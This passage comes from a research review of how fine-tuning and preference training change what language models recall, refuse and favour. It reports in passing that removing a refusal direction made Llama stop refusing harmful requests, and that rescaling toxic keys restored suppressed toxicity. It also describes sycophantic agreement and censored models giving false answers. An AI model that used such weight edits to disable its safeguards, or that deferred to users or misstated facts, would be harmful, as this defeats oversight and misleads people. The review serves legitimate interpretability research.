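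It is less clear that interference erases facts. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of their models' errors may come from damaged recall of facts that the weights still hold. Palit and colleagues describe erosion as lasting forgetting, but they show only that more training on new facts does not reverse it. In their associative memory, erosion adds small changes to an old fact's hidden state, and the second matrix's weights for the old answers change by only about 10%. Similar new facts may therefore have outweighed the old fact rather than erased it. A relearning test on eroded facts could help settle this.

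Limited model capacity may also make some loss unavoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, but that capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting. Larger models that have trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune without loss. A network with no spare room must lose something old to store something new, and no prompt or correction will recover what was lost. Kaplan and colleagues' million random identifiers held too little information to test this limit.

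### How far the results reach

The clearest evidence that facts are hidden rather than erased comes from small models and artificial data. Palit and colleagues' transformers had eight layers, and their only pretrained model had about a billion weights. They chose new answers that did not appear in any of the old facts, a separation that would be rare in ordinary fine-tuning data. They expect the collapse to be more general than the recovery, which they think is probably weaker on real data. Their invented people and real products also differ in other ways besides whether a name hints at an answer.

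The shared shift also doesn't obviously explain Zheng and colleagues' results. They did not deliberately give their new people a separate set of answers, yet accuracy on the original people still collapsed within 150 steps. Palit and colleagues suggest only that a shift towards new answers may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe.

It is unknown what proportion of the facts that models stop recalling after ordinary post-training are erased and what proportion are only hidden. Harmon and colleagues identified thousands of individual answers that models lost, but did not try to recover them. Briefly retraining each model on some of the questions it can no longer answer, then testing it on the rest, would give a first estimate of how many of the lost answers were only hidden.

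## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Counting lost answers shows how much a model's output has changed, but not what changed in the network to cause it, so some researchers compare the insides of a base model and its post-trained version. They mostly find that the parts involved in recalling simple facts look much the same in both, while the parts that affect how the model uses a fact, or whether it answers at all, have changed more. That fits the selection view, but some of these comparisons would give the same result even if the model had lost a fair number of individual facts.

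### Tracing a fact through the layers

A transformer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token at every layer. Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. It copies these states from one run of the model into another, a technique called activation patching. Du and colleagues illustrate it with the sentences "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They first run the model on the true sentence and record the states. They then run it on the false sentence, which it labels FALSE. Finally, they run it on the false sentence again, but replace one state with the state from the same layer and position in the true run. If the label changes to TRUE, that state carried information that the label depends on.

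The score for each swap is

M = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

Suppose the model gives TRUE a probability of 5% for the Seattle sentence and FALSE the other 95%. The score is then −2.9. A swap that raises the probability of TRUE to 90% raises the score to 2.2, while a swap at an unimportant position leaves it near −2.9. Repeating the swap at every layer and position produces a map. The map for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 238 pairs of city sentences, showed influential states at the city, the country and the last token.

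Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct versions had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998. The sets also covered number comparisons, Spanish vocabulary and facts taken from another version's fine-tuning data. Mistral 7B gave similar results, except on one set where its fine-tuned version tended to call false statements true. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little effect on where a model stores its knowledge.

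The stored content can change even when its location doesn't. In the toy memory, replacing Milan's link to Italy with a link to Greece changes the numbers in W but not the place where the model looks up the answer. The map also partly shows how information travels. In the lowest layers, the state at a city's name contains little besides the name, so swapping that state is almost the same as changing the word in the sentence.

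The way Du and colleagues processed the maps could also hide losses. They averaged over all the facts in a set, rescaled each map to a fixed range and changed values in the lower half of that range to zero. If the tuned model had lost a tenth of the facts, so that swaps no longer affected its verdicts on them, the peaks would shrink by about a tenth and the rescaling would return them to their original height. Harmon and colleagues found that about a tenth of this model's answers went from right to wrong after instruction tuning, which is compatible with a correlation of 0.99.

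The task is also easy, because each statement supplies the answer and the model only has to judge whether it is true after seeing four solved examples. A model that can do this may still fail to produce the fact when asked. Rare facts would be harder to trace, because a model that barely recalls a fact gives no clear judgment to flip. A contested opinion has no agreed true sentence to start from.

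### Truth and refusal

Du and colleagues also swapped states between models. A state from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but a state from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones. But the new representations don't necessarily contain new facts, because the tuned model may encode the same answer in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

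They then looked for a direction that marks truth, by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones:

t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

The base and tuned Llama models had very similar directions. A classifier using the base model's direction correctly sorted 95.9% of the tuned model's states for city statements, and one using the tuned model's own direction sorted 94.7%. The two directions were about equally effective at changing the tuned model's verdicts when added to its states.

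Applying the same calculation to harmful and harmless requests gives a direction for refusal, and here the base and tuned models differed. Du and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from refusing harmful requests by removing a direction from its states, and to make it refuse harmless requests by adding one.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
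|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The size of the difference varies between models. In a small Qwen model, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares six other pairs of models and finds that the feed-forward layers produce a stronger refusal signal after post-training, even when both versions are given identical text.

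Post-training seems to change the mechanisms that produce refusals more than it changes how the model represents what is true. A tuned model that declines to explain something may therefore represent the relevant facts much as its base model did.

### Old content, new route

An earlier experiment traced how preference training can suppress something without deleting it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model even then, produce less toxic text. They treated each feed-forward layer as a key-value memory whose output is

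Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the incoming state, kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is its value and σ is a function that keeps most values close to zero unless x matches the key. Some of the values made insults and obscenities more likely.

DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic values and their keys hardly changed. Tiny changes to many earlier weights shifted the incoming states away from the toxic keys, so the values contributed less. In the toy memory, this corresponds to leaving a link intact but no longer supplying its key as input.

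Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making seven of the toxic keys ten times as large, which brought the score back to 0.458. This change used only the tuned model's own weights, so it is good evidence that the toxic content had survived. But a tendency to swear is broader than a single fact, and DPO did not specifically require the model to replace one answer with another.

Newer models show some of the same persistence. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the matrix that produces the final token scores. Fine-tuning left this matrix almost unchanged in Gemma-2-2B but reorganised it substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even in the Qwen model, groups of objectionable words found in the base model's matrix remained after tuning.

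Post-training can also leave the route to an answer unchanged but strengthen a competing route. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt asserts a wrong answer. For example, it might choose helium when asked directly but hydrogen after a user says the answer is hydrogen. They patched individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and measured how far each patch shifted the model back towards its original answer, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery).

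In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest heads for retrieving answers had an average effect of about 0.12 both before and after post-training. For the ten heads that carried the user's asserted opinion, the average rose from 0.051 to 0.116. This overstates the general change, because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third. Some of the difference may come from the chat format, which only the tuned model used. Still, a model could plausibly keep a fact but stop expressing it in this way, since retrieval works as before but the user's opinion counts for more.

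### Undoing the largest changes

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses its knowledge, many of the changes to its weights may be unnecessary for answering factual questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested this on five Llama models. They grouped questions about places by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, then fine-tuned the models on different numbers of questions from each group.

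In one study, models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. The 1,920 examples were completely unfamiliar facts, while the 240 were facts that the base model got right between a quarter and half of the time. When both sets contained unfamiliar facts, Llama 3 8B scored about 9 percentage points lower with the larger set. When both contained the partly familiar facts, it scored less than 2 points lower. The familiarity of the facts therefore mattered much more than their number.

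Ye and colleagues then ranked the weights by relative change, |new − old| / |old|, and restored the original values of those that had changed most. The table shows accuracy on other questions about places after training on 1,920 examples. The columns show how often the base model had completed the training facts correctly.

| Weights restored | Never | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
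| None | 45.0% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 49.9% | 61.1% | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 6.9% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Restoring 20% of the weights almost completely reversed the harm from training on more unfamiliar facts. It barely affected what the model had learned from those facts, as accuracy on the training questions fell only from 16.6% to 15.2%.

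Those 20% of weights account for over 90% of the total relative change, which is the basis for the claim that up to 90% of the updates did not help the model's knowledge. But relative change exaggerates movements in weights that start near zero. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of 0.1, although it moved 50 times as far. Undoing 90% of the relative change may therefore leave much of the absolute change in place.

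The recovery doesn't show that the old facts survived fine-tuning, because it came from restoring some of the original weights. Restoring every weight would return the base model with all its facts, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the collapse at 60%. The model may have lost the question format it learned in fine-tuning.

### Large changes and important ones

Where a change occurs may matter as well as its size. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a small model, it learned a task but almost no new facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) looks at layer depth, comparing base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

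They measured how similarly the two versions represent a collection of texts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 through most of the network and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. When they fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model themselves, the attention weights in its final layer changed about twice as much as those in its early layers. They conclude that new information overwrites old features in the top layers, and that most forgetting happens there.

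Zhao and colleagues' own layer swaps give little support to that conclusion. Putting the last fifth of the SFT version's layers into the 13-billion-weight base model lowered its MMLU score by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. If fine-tuning had overwritten many facts in the top layers, transferring them should have lowered the score more. However, the researchers did not track individual facts, so gains on some could have hidden losses on others.

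In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that early layers can be decisive even if they change less. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Answering doesn't require recalling a fact, because all the evidence is in the text. Probes trained on the models' internal states could usually distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' own answers were often near chance or worse, and post-training made them less accurate on average.

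Laubrock then combined layers from different versions of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, and tested the resulting models on textbook summaries. The score is zero if a model distinguishes AI texts from human texts at chance level, and negative if it tends to rate the human texts as more AI-like.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base version | 0.43 |
| SFT version | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 |
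| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 |

The first quarter of the network determined whether the base model's ability survived, regardless of which version supplied the later layers. Both combinations fell outside the range of the two original models, so mixing layers also had its own effects. On short chat messages, the first eight SFT layers were not enough to reproduce the change.

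### From representation to answer

Activation patching showed which parts of the prompt carried the difference. At layer 16, replacing the Apertus base model's states for the text with those of the SFT version left its score at 0.43, but replacing the states for the question that followed lowered it to −0.42. So by the middle of the network, SFT had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states for the text also carried part of the difference.

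Laubrock found the opposite effect on negated statements about geography, such as one saying that a city is not in a certain country. Judging these does require stored facts. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use that information in their answers. Post-training largely corrected this. This is a clear case of models learning to express what they already represented, although it again involves simple facts and true-or-false judgments.

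Fine-tuning can improve the link between a model's representations and its answers in one setting while worsening it in another. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news articles were AI-written to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to rank human writing as more likely to be AI-written than actual AI writing. This happened because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. Probe results on the model's internal states for the texts themselves changed little.

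## How later training shifts answers on contested questions

Questions about immigration or the death penalty have no correct answer that fine-tuning could make a model forget. A base model learns opposing arguments about them from web text and can usually take more than one side. If fine-tuning mostly selects among answers learned in pretraining, its effect should be easiest to see on these questions.

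### Survey answers before and after tuning

An early comparison used opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65. For a question with N options, the score is

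A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability must move to turn one set of answers into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model always picks the fourth, W is 3 and the score is 0.

The base models answered most like people with low incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback answered most like liberal, well-educated and well-off people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always have this effect. The table compares one OpenAI base model with the most heavily tuned one.

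| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, leaned towards liberals, but its answers were further from theirs than the base model's were. On most questions it put over 99% of its probability on one option, such as approving of Joe Biden, and real groups are rarely so united. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's answers towards its most common choice, the tuned model matched the exaggerated answers of liberals and moderates well. Tuning seems to have changed both which answer the model favoured and how strongly it favoured it.

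These models are long out of date, and their developers published little about the training. The comparison is therefore between products rather than between one model before and after a known change.

### Stances that form early

Bhatia and colleagues did the training themselves and measured the model's stances as training progressed. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint the model wrote five responses to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

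"Drift" is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. "Drift time" is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, using two public datasets, neither of which was designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and responses.

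Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of staying neutral on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. The first checkpoint was at roughly that point, after about 64,000 examples, so the change may have happened much sooner. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca barely changed its probability of staying neutral (+0.01) but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

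The datasets had leanings similar to those of the models trained on them. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. A model trained on them may therefore mainly learn to decline rather than to give balanced answers.

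"Support" also does not mean a consistent politics, because the topics include both abortion and the death penalty. A model that agrees with whatever it is asked about would score as supportive on both. It may learn some of that habit from Alpaca, whose responses came from text-davinci-003, the same model that put nearly all its probability on one survey answer.

### When preference training moves a stance

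Bhatia and colleagues then gave the SFT models preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO, using two standard public datasets of about 61,000 pairs each. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It trains the model until the chosen response is more probable per token than the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how much support changed with one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
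|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The paper describes these changes as minimal, which is fair for DPO but not for every entry. SimPO's shift on climate is larger than the 0.15 shift on immigration that Alpaca produced during SFT. Still, most of the changes are well below the 0.38 shift from WildChat.

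The data explain much of this. In these datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually take nearly the same stance and differ more in length, tone and style. A model can learn a great deal from such pairs without receiving any consistent signal about immigration.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one set of runs the supporting response was the chosen one, and in the other set the opposing response was. Here are the changes in the favoured stance for the Llama model that had SFT on WildChat:

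| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate change action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can change a stance a lot when the chosen and rejected responses differ on it. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favoured but moves it only partway towards others. Abortion is a clear exception. The model's probability of opposing it rose by 0.90, which means it was at most 10% beforehand and at least 90% afterwards.

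The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. But PPO had a large effect on the model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca. When the training favoured opposition, that model's opposition rose by 0.35 on abortion, 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on progressive economic policy.

Sampling may explain the difference. PPO can reward only the answers a model generates, and the published changes imply that at least 17% of the Alpaca model's answers already opposed abortion, so PPO had more of these answers to reward than it did with the WildChat model. This explanation is tentative, partly because the drift values printed for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical throughout, and one set is probably a copying error.

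Bhatia and colleagues chose each method's settings from common practice, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as that of PPO or SimPO. Some of DPO's larger effect may therefore come from larger training steps rather than from the method itself.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Real training data usually contain several opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions from Santurkar and colleagues' collection and kept those on which the majorities of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people with different levels of education, and evangelical Protestants with people who were not.

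The party comparison used 100 questions for training, each with 25 rewordings, and another 100 only for testing. Its eleven training sets varied the share of Democratic answers, p, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with Republican answers making up the rest.

They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO, in either order. Every stage except the last in each path used an even mixture.

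The agreement score compares the number of questions on which the model's top answer matches the Democratic majority, n₁, with the number on which it matches the Republican majority, n₂:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

Amp = Agr − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr if p < 0.5

After supervised fine-tuning on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, which gives an amplification score of 0.12 (0.72 − 0.60). With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 in the Republican direction.

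The next table gives the average amplification for party, in percentage points, on questions that the training covered.

| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

The path that ends with DPO followed by GRPO amplifies least. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model so confident that most of the eight answers sampled for GRPO are the same, and therefore receive nearly the same reward and provide little training signal.

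Amplification persisted when the researchers added five maths, science and general-knowledge examples for every opinion example, and when they started from models that were already instruction-tuned. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved in the direction of the mixture, but mostly by less than the mixture itself. Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the amplification, but not the preference.

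### What the amplification score leaves open

The agreement score counts only a model's top answers, so it can make a small lean look large. Suppose 60% of the rewordings of every question are paired with the Democratic answer, and a model learns to give that answer a probability of 60%. Its top answer is then Democratic on every question, so its agreement score is 1 and its amplification is 0.40, even though its probabilities match the data exactly.

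Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full probabilities, measuring whether a model's distribution of answers was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans. Amplification shrank, especially after SFT, but remained. This check has a similar weakness when the two groups nearly agree. If Democrats split 55–45 on a question with two options and Republicans split 45–55, a model that splits 60–40 counts as completely Democratic.

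Some of the amplification after SFT may therefore be accurate copying. DPO's effect is harder to explain this way because DPO made the models much more confident. With an even mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, on a scale from 0 (equal probabilities) to 1 (certainty).

A more serious reason for doubt is that the models apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers at least as much as the opinions beside them. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers chose more Republican ones. Replacing the option numbers with letters weakened the effect, most strongly on the training paths that included DPO or GRPO.

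Three ordinary instruction-tuned models also changed their answers most when the options were reversed. A preference that changes with the order of the options is weak evidence of what a model would write in a conversation. The free-form responses in Bhatia and colleagues' study are better evidence of that.

### Replacing an earlier preference

Developers often train a model that already leans one way. To study this, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven Llama models whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each on all eleven mixtures.

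After a second round of SFT, the model agreed equally with the two parties when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting preference. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to their starting preferences. A strongly Republican model became neutral only when 70% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democratic answer.

The training objectives predict this difference. SFT tries to match the proportions in its data, whatever the model did before. For DPO, let p be the share of pairs that prefer answer a to answer b, and let Δ be the change in the log-odds of a against b since the start of the stage. The average loss is

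L = −p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p. Solving for Δ gives

new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

This is also re-weighting, because the result still depends on the old probabilities. Training multiplies the model's old odds by the odds in the mixture raised to the power 1/β. With an even mixture, this factor is 1 and nothing changes. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. A 60% majority then multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which moves a model from 50% to 98%.

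The same exponent helps explain how long an old preference can last. If a model gives the Republican answer a probability of 99.9%, DPO has to multiply the odds of the Democratic answer by 999 to make the two equally likely. That takes a mixture with about two-thirds Democratic preferences, close to the 70% that Liu and colleagues needed. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because actual training may stop before it reaches the minimum.

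GRPO had even more trouble shifting a model that already leaned strongly one way. None of the eleven mixtures made the most Republican Llama model neutral, even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the model almost never sampled one. Combining DPO and GRPO could also preserve the earlier lean. When DPO came first, between four and eight of the eleven starting models never reached equal agreement, depending on the model family.

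Liu and colleagues also looked for the earlier preference after later training had reversed it. They halved the weight changes from the last stage and counted how many answers returned to the other party's majority view. For models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, 94% of answers returned if DPO had made the change and 38% if a second round of SFT had. For changes in the other direction, the figures were 59% and 39%.

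The results suggest that an earlier preference is easier to recover after DPO than after SFT. They don't prove that the old preference survived intact, because halving the last update also restores part of the earlier weights. The same objection applies to repairs that recover forgotten facts.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated tasks

A model can also learn to favour one side of a contested question from data that contain no opinions. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposite preferences. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge and grade-school maths. The researchers trained three kinds of student on each set of answers, then asked the students the opinion questions.

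On average, students leaned slightly towards their own teacher's preference. The table shows the difference in agreement score between students of opposite teachers, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

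The gaps were positive for every training path, attribute, student and source of questions that Liu and colleagues averaged over, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They are also small, with the students showing 2% to 9% of their teachers' gap on the covered questions.

It is unclear what the students learned. On the common-sense test, where the options are numbered 1 and 2, teachers with opposite preferences differed by as much as 65 points in how often they answered "1". A student could learn to favour one number and carry that habit over to numbered opinion questions. But the effect also appeared with lettered options and with written maths solutions, so option numbers cannot explain all of it.

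The students were base models with little practice in the survey format, so small differences between them could also reflect, in part, how well they learned to use it. Liu and colleagues did not score their larger base models because those models chose the first option at least 95% of the time, whatever the question.

### Facts that a model knows but seldom gives

Some politically sensitive questions have factual answers. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about 12 such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model's responses.

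The Qwen3 models often refused to answer, changed the subject or made false statements. Asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, for example, Qwen3 usually replied that the government had always protected them. Yet the models sometimes answered the same questions accurately. The facts they gave include details that would be hard to guess, such as the use of the Goddess of Democracy statue as a symbol of the 1989 protests, so the models have these facts stored even though they do not always express them.

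Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept those on which Qwen3 32B was least accurate, preferring questions it sometimes got right. This selection makes the models look less accurate than they would on a random set of questions about the same topics, so the results don't measure how often the models answer falsely in general. The selection also leaves out any fact that training may have removed completely, since a model could never give a correct answer about it.

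Such a model resembles a version of the toy memory in which Italy is still linked to Milan but the output is usually Greece. It is less certain when the official account became dominant, because Casademunt and colleagues tested finished models and the developers have not released their training data. Post-training may have taught the models to withhold what they had already learned, but pretraining on Chinese websites that repeat official accounts could have made those accounts highly probable from the start.

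One comparison suggests that the starting model matters. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a version of Meta's Llama on the output of its own model R1, and this version made false statements about the sensitive topics much less often than R1 did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest this may be because the original Llama had no such censorship. The result also fits the small gaps Liu and colleagues found, since in both cases the student model took on only part of its teacher's behaviour.

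### What pretraining contributed

Bhatia and colleagues chose to exclude pretraining and start their measurements at the base model. Liu and colleagues could not measure their base models' preferences. Both studies show how later training changes a model's position, but not how much of its final position existed before that training.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined both pre-training and post-training data, using Olmo 3 and two older open models. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from most of the datasets, leaving out collections of code and maths. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, with one deciding when they disagreed.

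They also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, the score for a dataset is

S = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To score the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a dataset's eight scores and those of the Olmo 3 model trained on it.

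| Olmo 3 data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The fine-tuning data contain a smaller share of political text than the pretraining data, but their political text leans further left. The imbalance in every dataset could be larger than measured, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests.

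The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on each issue. Its answers were weaker and less consistent, partly because base models are poor at following instructions. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between a model's stances and its data is mostly in place after pretraining, and that later stages change the strength of those stances more than their direction. We would expect this if the re-weighting view is right.

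The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight issues, so the plausible range for the correlation between the base model and its pretraining data is 0.62 to 0.99. A rise from 0.91 to 0.96 could easily be noise. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strength, so it would stay the same if training doubled a model's score on every issue.

The pretraining and mid-training datasets for all three models also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo 3's answers would therefore probably correlate strongly with the pretraining data of an unrelated model. The match between Olmo 3's answers and its own pretraining data is consistent with the model having learned its stances there, but it can't show which documents mattered or separate their effect from that of similar text used later.

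Counting documents is especially limited for DPO. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO's effect depends on whether the chosen response takes a different stance from the rejected one. A dataset full of left-leaning responses could still fail to shift the model left if both responses in each pair leaned left equally.

A direct test would change the political text in pretraining, keep every later stage the same and compare the finished models. Tice and colleagues ran this kind of test with documents about how AI systems behave, and the differences between their models persisted after SFT and DPO. Ceron and colleagues call for experiments that change the training data and measure the effect on political stances, but their own study compares existing models.

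## Why a final view is hard to trace to its training data

Olmo 3's stances match its pretraining data overall, but that match doesn't identify the documents behind any one stance. Tracing a view means finding the documents or examples without which the model would answer differently. The direct way to find them is to remove some data, retrain the model and compare its answers. Doing that for each of the billions of documents in a pretraining set is too expensive for anyone.

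The result also depends on how the training data is changed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing one mixture of data with another. Estimating the effect of one of these changes doesn't tell us the effects of the others.

### Different histories, same answers

Take the model that supports a policy 76% of the time, stays neutral 17% of the time and opposes it 7% of the time. It may have learned a fairly balanced mixture in pretraining and then received a reward for support. Or it may have read one-sided text in pretraining and received no reward for any stance. Solving the re-weighting formula for the reward shows that many other histories are possible:

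r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + c

Here π₀ and π* are the probabilities before and after training, and c can be any constant. If the model starts with a nonzero probability on every stance, there is a reward that leads to the same final split. The table gives three examples with β = 0.5, listing support, neutral and oppose in that order.

| Pretraining | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
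| Fairly balanced | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 |
| One-sided in favour | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 |
| Mostly opposed | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 2.17, 1.07, 0 | 0.76, 0.17, 0.07 |

One can distinguish these histories by questioning a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the reward training, which would support the policy 30%, 76% or 10% of the time, depending on the history. Asking the finished models about the policy would not reveal the difference, however many times one asked.

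*Where do LLM values come from* uses Olmo 3's public checkpoints in this way. The researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model 43,960 queries at five points in its training. Each query was an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The ranking of values changed most during the Instruct version's SFT and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Much of the change reflected how readily the model refused requests, so the ranking doesn't cleanly measure 265 separate values, but it does show when the model changed.

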